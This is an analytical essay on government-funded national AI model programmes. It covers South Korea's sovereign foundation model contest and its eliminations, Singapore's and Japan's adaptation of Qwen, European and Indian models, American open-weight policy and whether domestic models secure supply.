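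Outsiders began checking the models within days of their release. They measured how closely the weights matched those of Chinese models, since two models trained separately should have little in common. The first accusation of copying, against Upstage, failed. It relied on a small group of weights that come out similar in many unrelated models, and Upstage opened its training records to prove that it had started from scratch. Critics then found a close match between Naver's vision encoder and Alibaba's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. An encoder is a separate, smaller network that turns pictures or sound into numbers the main model can use.

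Naver replied that it could swap the encoder for one of its own as the model developed further (The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*). The ministry disqualified Naver anyway in January 2026 and also eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score. LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100 (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026).

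Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued in Digital Today that the ministry was testing the wrong thing, because a country needs the right and the ability to modify and run a model, which doesn't require building it from scratch. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defended the decision, arguing that a model meant for national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence.

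Naver's use of a Qwen encoder posed little risk to its supply, because Alibaba cannot withdraw Qwen's usual Apache 2.0 licence from a user who keeps to its terms. Naver also made good on its claim in June 2026, when it published its own encoder, built for a small model that analyses drone footage, radio traffic and documents for the military (Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026)).

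The rule makes more sense as a test of skill. A team that has trained every part of a model can make the next version without waiting for Alibaba. Inspectors can also use training logs to verify that weights are newly trained, which is much easier than verifying "control". The ministry's main mistake was clarifying the rule too late. Kan and colleagues report that it settled what teams could borrow only after they had submitted their models.

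### Motif's elimination

Naver, NC AI and Kakao, another large internet company, declined to compete for the vacant place, which went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff that had raised $17 million. All four remaining teams published new models in July 2026, and the ministry asked the testing company Artificial Analysis to score them on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

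Motif 3 scored 47, ahead of Upstage's model at 37, SK Telecom's at 35 and LG's at 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). LG had led the January benchmarks, so a team's rank depends on which tests the organisers choose. The ministry said Motif 3 was tenth in the world and the best model from any country other than the United States and China, but it eliminated Motif on August 18.

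This happened because of how the contest was scored. Benchmarks were worth 40 points, a panel of ten experts 35 and user tests 25. The index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index would have been worth only four points in the contest if the ministry converted scores proportionally. Kan and colleagues said Motif came last with both the experts and the users. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert review and five apart in the user tests. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had outstanding technology but had scored somewhat lower on usability and practical application.

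Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Kan and colleagues called the result baffling, because the criteria for the expert review were vague, users knew which company had made each model, and categories like "ecosystem impact" favour large companies. But they acknowledged that Motif might have trained its model to do well on tests. Artificial Analysis, which the ministry had asked about this, found no sign of systematic memorisation (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*).

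The ministry's weighting still has some merit. A government that wants hospitals and factories to use a domestic model should care whether a company can support it for years, and a high score does not show that. But the ministry could have measured this directly. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed testing response times, running costs and results in real workplaces (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). Lee would also cap the weight of foreign rankings at 20% to 30%, so that the state does not pay teams to climb them.

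The experts reportedly also worried that foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad. Kan and colleagues found this puzzling, since the rules require every team to publish its work. Published weights cannot be recalled, but a country that wants successor models needs the people who built the originals, and those people can leave. Kan and colleagues think the elimination may push Motif to move abroad for money and chips.

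### Korea adds a second programme

The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026. A ministry official valued this at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for the six months.

By September the ministry had doubts about its own plan. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said the evaluation system was behind global standards. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials now plan to spend 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, on a separate programme for frontier models, starting in March 2027. The original contest will continue, with two finalists due in February, but Bae described its aim more modestly as getting closer to the open-weight models used around the world, which in practice mostly means Chinese models.

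Bae argues that industry does not always need the largest model, and that cost, speed, security and specialisation matter too. Seong-yeop Lee doubts that the two programmes can coexist, because companies and public bodies will choose the stronger model if the second programme succeeds. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, pointed out that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the government designed the contest. That criticism is hard to answer, because the target of 95% of the best model's performance rises every few months and the original budget did not rise with it.

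### Singapore and Japan build on Qwen

Singapore instead moved from training its own models to adapting foreign ones. AI Singapore trained its first two SEA-LION models, with three billion and seven billion weights, from scratch in 2023 under a S$70 million national programme. It then adapted Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version of SEA-LION v4 based on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on text in 119 languages and dialects.

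Neither version would qualify in Korea. But AI Singapore has kept its own regional data and tests of Southeast Asian languages, which have let it move between three foreign suppliers in about two years. If Alibaba stopped publishing, AI Singapore could return to Gemma, for which it already has a version of SEA-LION v4. It could not maintain the same quality without a foreign base model.

ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, has followed a similar path, using computing that Japan's industry ministry subsidises through its GENIAC programme. It trained the French model Mixtral further on Japanese text in 2024 and did the same with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in 2025. Japan also pays for models trained from scratch, such as Fugaku-LLM, which Lawfare included in a 2024 list of national models. The Japanese state has paid for both Chinese-based and fully Japanese models, without deciding that only one kind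 counts as domestic.

Close American partners have made the same choice as Singapore. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the researchers behind the CNAS index, notes that a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5, only months after a large American-backed data centre was announced there. In January 2026 the university released a second version, built on its own 70-billion-weight base model.

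### Europe and India train smaller models

Europe has one company, Mistral, whose models compete with the Chinese developers' on size. It released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, and the model entered Arena's ranking of open models in sixth place. Private investors pay for most of Mistral's work. The largest is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025. Other European governments have not united in support of the company. Consensus Drift found that Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland had built on Mistral's models, but that no new national project did so in the rest of 2025 after Poland announced its model that February.

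Public projects in Europe are much smaller. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch and published its weights, data and code in September 2025. In the EU's main project, OpenEuroLLM, 20 organisations are working together to build open models for all the EU's official languages. The project runs for three years, during which DeepSeek or Alibaba will release several generations of models. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU programme. Shared equally, that would be about €620,000 a year for each organisation, in addition to time on European supercomputers.

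India has 11 AI projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. The start-up Sarvam trained its two main models from scratch and presented them at the Delhi summit in February 2026. The government let it use 4,096 Nvidia chips at a subsidised price. Sarvam said the larger model had about a sixth as many weights as DeepSeek-R1, which was by then more than a year old, and beat it on many tests.

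| Model | Method | Weights | Public money | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4, Qwen version (Singapore) | Continued training | 32 billion | S$70 million for the programme from 2023 | Qwen with better Southeast Asian languages |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | From scratch | 70 billion | Computing on a state supercomputer | Well behind the leading models |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | From scratch | 675 billion | Mostly private money | Sixth among open models on Arena at release |
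| Sarvam 105B (India) | From scratch | 105 billion | About 990 million rupees ($11 million) in chip subsidies | Ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on many tests, by its own account |
| Kimi K3 (China), for comparison | From scratch | 2.8 trillion | | Among the strongest open models |

Size is only a rough guide to quality, and Motif 3 outperformed Korean models more than twice as large. But CNAS judges that every national model trained from scratch is far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion weights.

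### American open models

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, endorsed open-weight models. It said they could become global standards in business and research, and that the country needed leading ones "founded on American values". It left each developer to decide whether to publish its models. The support it offered was mainly easier access to computing, including through the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of that scheme in 2024 to give researchers and teachers data and computing power (House Science Committee, 2026), and did not design it to train a rival to Kimi.

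Two weeks after the plan, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Nvidia releases much of the training data for its Nemotron models as well as the weights. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes everything from the development of its Olmo models, including the full training data and intermediate versions, though the largest Olmo 3 model has only 32 billion weights.

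Newer companies have joined them. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models. Arcee AI, a company of about 30 people, trained the 400-billion-weight Trinity Large for about $20 million. Thinking Machines, a start-up with $2 billion in early funding, published Inkling. Kan and colleagues ranked Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra as the two best American open models at the start of September 2026, and put Motif 3 well ahead of both. Meta's Muse Spark Open became the leading American open model in October.

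### Why the best weights stay closed

A company that can sell access to a model loses most of that income when it publishes the weights. In an invented example, a model costs $300 million to train and $2 to run per million output tokens. If the owner keeps the model closed and charges $12, it makes $10 per million tokens and recovers the training cost after 30 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, inference providers can offer the model without having paid for the training, and competition might push the price to $2.50. The owner would then make 50 cents per million tokens and need 600 trillion tokens, twenty times as many, while sharing customers with the other providers. The example fits the pattern on OpenRouter, where closed models take nearly all the revenue.

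Companies therefore tend to publish models that are smaller or weaker than their best, or to publish when they earn money from something else. OpenAI released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. Nvidia has the clearest motive for giving models away, because free models create more buyers for its hardware. Kan and colleagues point out that selling access to the best closed models earns more per chip than any other use, so OpenAI and Anthropic could end up buying most of Nvidia's output. Several of Nvidia's biggest customers are also designing their own chips.

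Such motives can change quickly. In spring 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its existing form, because internal tests run before the company added safeguards had found high-risk chemical and biological abilities. Meta published an open version six months later. A government that had planned its own model around Llama would have had no say in either decision.

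### Who might pay

The House Homeland Security Committee and a partner House committee found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers demand, and put "Build the American Alternative" first among their aims. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, their chairmen urged President Trump to give developers of open-weight models access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use the resulting models. They said this would give private companies more confidence.

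Free computing would remove one of the largest costs, and Korea has provided useful help without enormous spending. Each Korean team's chips are worth about $60 million a year. The best-known American grant, from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, gives Ai2 $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. Washington could support several teams at the Korean level for less than the $5 billion it set aside to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. But chips alone will not reproduce the unusually small and focused team that built Motif's model.

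Government purchasing of open models may do little to support their developers. When an agency uses Nemotron through a cloud company, it pays the cloud company. Unless the contract sends part of the fee to the developer, or pays the developer to maintain the model, the federal market for open models could grow large without funding any new ones.

Others mainly want the government to avoid hindering developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls new policies that hold back American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for developers who release weights. This would help companies that fear lawsuits over how others use their models, but would not address the lost revenue, which is the bigger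 obstacle for the companies with the best models.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives a different reason for public money. If developers everywhere are going to build on open models, Hedlin would rather they used American ones designed to be safer. But users can often strip out an open model's safeguards, whichever country it comes from. Nvidia and the other AI companies that signed its July letter in favour of open weights accept that these carry "real and distinct risks". An American model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would help criminals just as much. Public funding could pay for more testing before release, and a developer that does not need the model to make money could delay releasing it.

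Groups of customers that each need a private model, such as banks or hospitals, could also share the cost of training one, much as companies share the cost of maintaining Linux. But non-members would get the same model for free, which is probably why such groups have not become a major source of funding.

### Does a domestic model secure the supply?

Governments most often defend these programmes as protection against losing access. What that protection is worth depends on which supply fails.

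| What happens | Customer of a foreign API | Country with an adapted foreign model | Country that trains from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier or its government cuts off the service | Loses the model at once | Keeps its model | Keeps its model |
| Foreign developers stop publishing new weights | Can still buy access | Keeps its model, gets no better base | Can train a successor |
| The United States stops selling it advanced chips | Can keep using the service | Can run its model on existing chips | The same, but successors come late or not at all |
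| The state stops paying | Not affected | Its model slowly goes out of date | Its model goes out of date, and the team breaks up |

A downloaded copy of Qwen protects a country from a sudden cut-off, like the American order of June 2026, just as well as a model it spent hundreds of millions of dollars training would. Training from scratch adds protection only if foreign developers all stop publishing good models. China's draft export rules make that more likely, but Meta's return makes it less likely. The supply would end only if developers in the United States, China and France all stopped publishing.

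Kan and colleagues describe a customer for whom the second case would be serious. A company that must keep all its data on its own machines could find in 2028 that the best model it can install dates from 2027, while competitors use much better ones through an API. Defence ministries and some hospitals are already in that position. For them, a domestic developer is worth paying for even if it stays a year behind, provided the gap does not keep widening.

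Stopping the gap from widening is expensive. At the current rate, computing for Korea's two finalists will cost about 160 billion won a year, or $120 million, before salaries and data. The frontier programme would cost many times more. A government also has to keep paying, because a two-year-old model is of little use to anyone who can download a current one for free. Singapore has shown that an adapted model costs far less to renew. A country with a small budget therefore gets more protection from its own data, tests and trained staff than from a small model built from scratch.

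Chips are the weakest point for every country in the table. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. CNAS concludes that national data centres built to escape American cloud companies only move the dependence to another layer of American technology. South Korea has promising chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, but Kan and colleagues judge them well behind Nvidia and AMD. South Korea does have leverage, because Nvidia badly needs the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make for AI chips. Switzerland, Singapore and India have no comparable leverage. The Biden administration planned to limit chip purchases by all three, among other countries, under the AI Diffusion rule.

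An American ban on chip exports would at least take effect more slowly than an API cut-off. Chips that a country already owns keep working for years, so it could go on using its existing models long after the ban stopped it from training better ones. A country could prepare by keeping spare computing capacity at home. Korean companies plan 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029, though Kan and colleagues expect much of that capacity to serve Anthropic and OpenAI.

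### Who uses the domestic models

There is little public evidence that people use these models. The CNAS index records budgets, partners and whether a project is operational, but not how many people use the result. Korea's ministry credited SK Telecom with large commercial deployments and Upstage with building its model into Daum, a Korean internet portal, but it did not publish usage figures with its August decision. The 185 members of the public who helped judge the models were testing them for the contest.

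The best-documented case is a small project in the Swiss canton of Ticino, which fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton needed a model that it could run privately and train for a single job, but it did not need a frontier model. Officials elsewhere who handle tax files or medical records have similar needs. The comparison with Llama Scout doesn't show whether Ticino needed Apertus, since fine-tuning Qwen might have produced an equally good translator.

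SEA-LION has some value as a base for other models. The Indonesian technology group GoTo and the phone company Indosat used an earlier version to build Sahabat-AI, a model for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese. Other developers can build on most national models in the same way, since 43 of the 50 in Consensus Drift's count are open or due to be.

A government could test business demand for its domestic model by offering it alongside Qwen and Muse Spark Open on the same public cloud, at the same price, and publishing each model's share of requests. Korea's third evaluation would be a good place to start, because the ministry has not yet agreed the rules with the three remaining teams.
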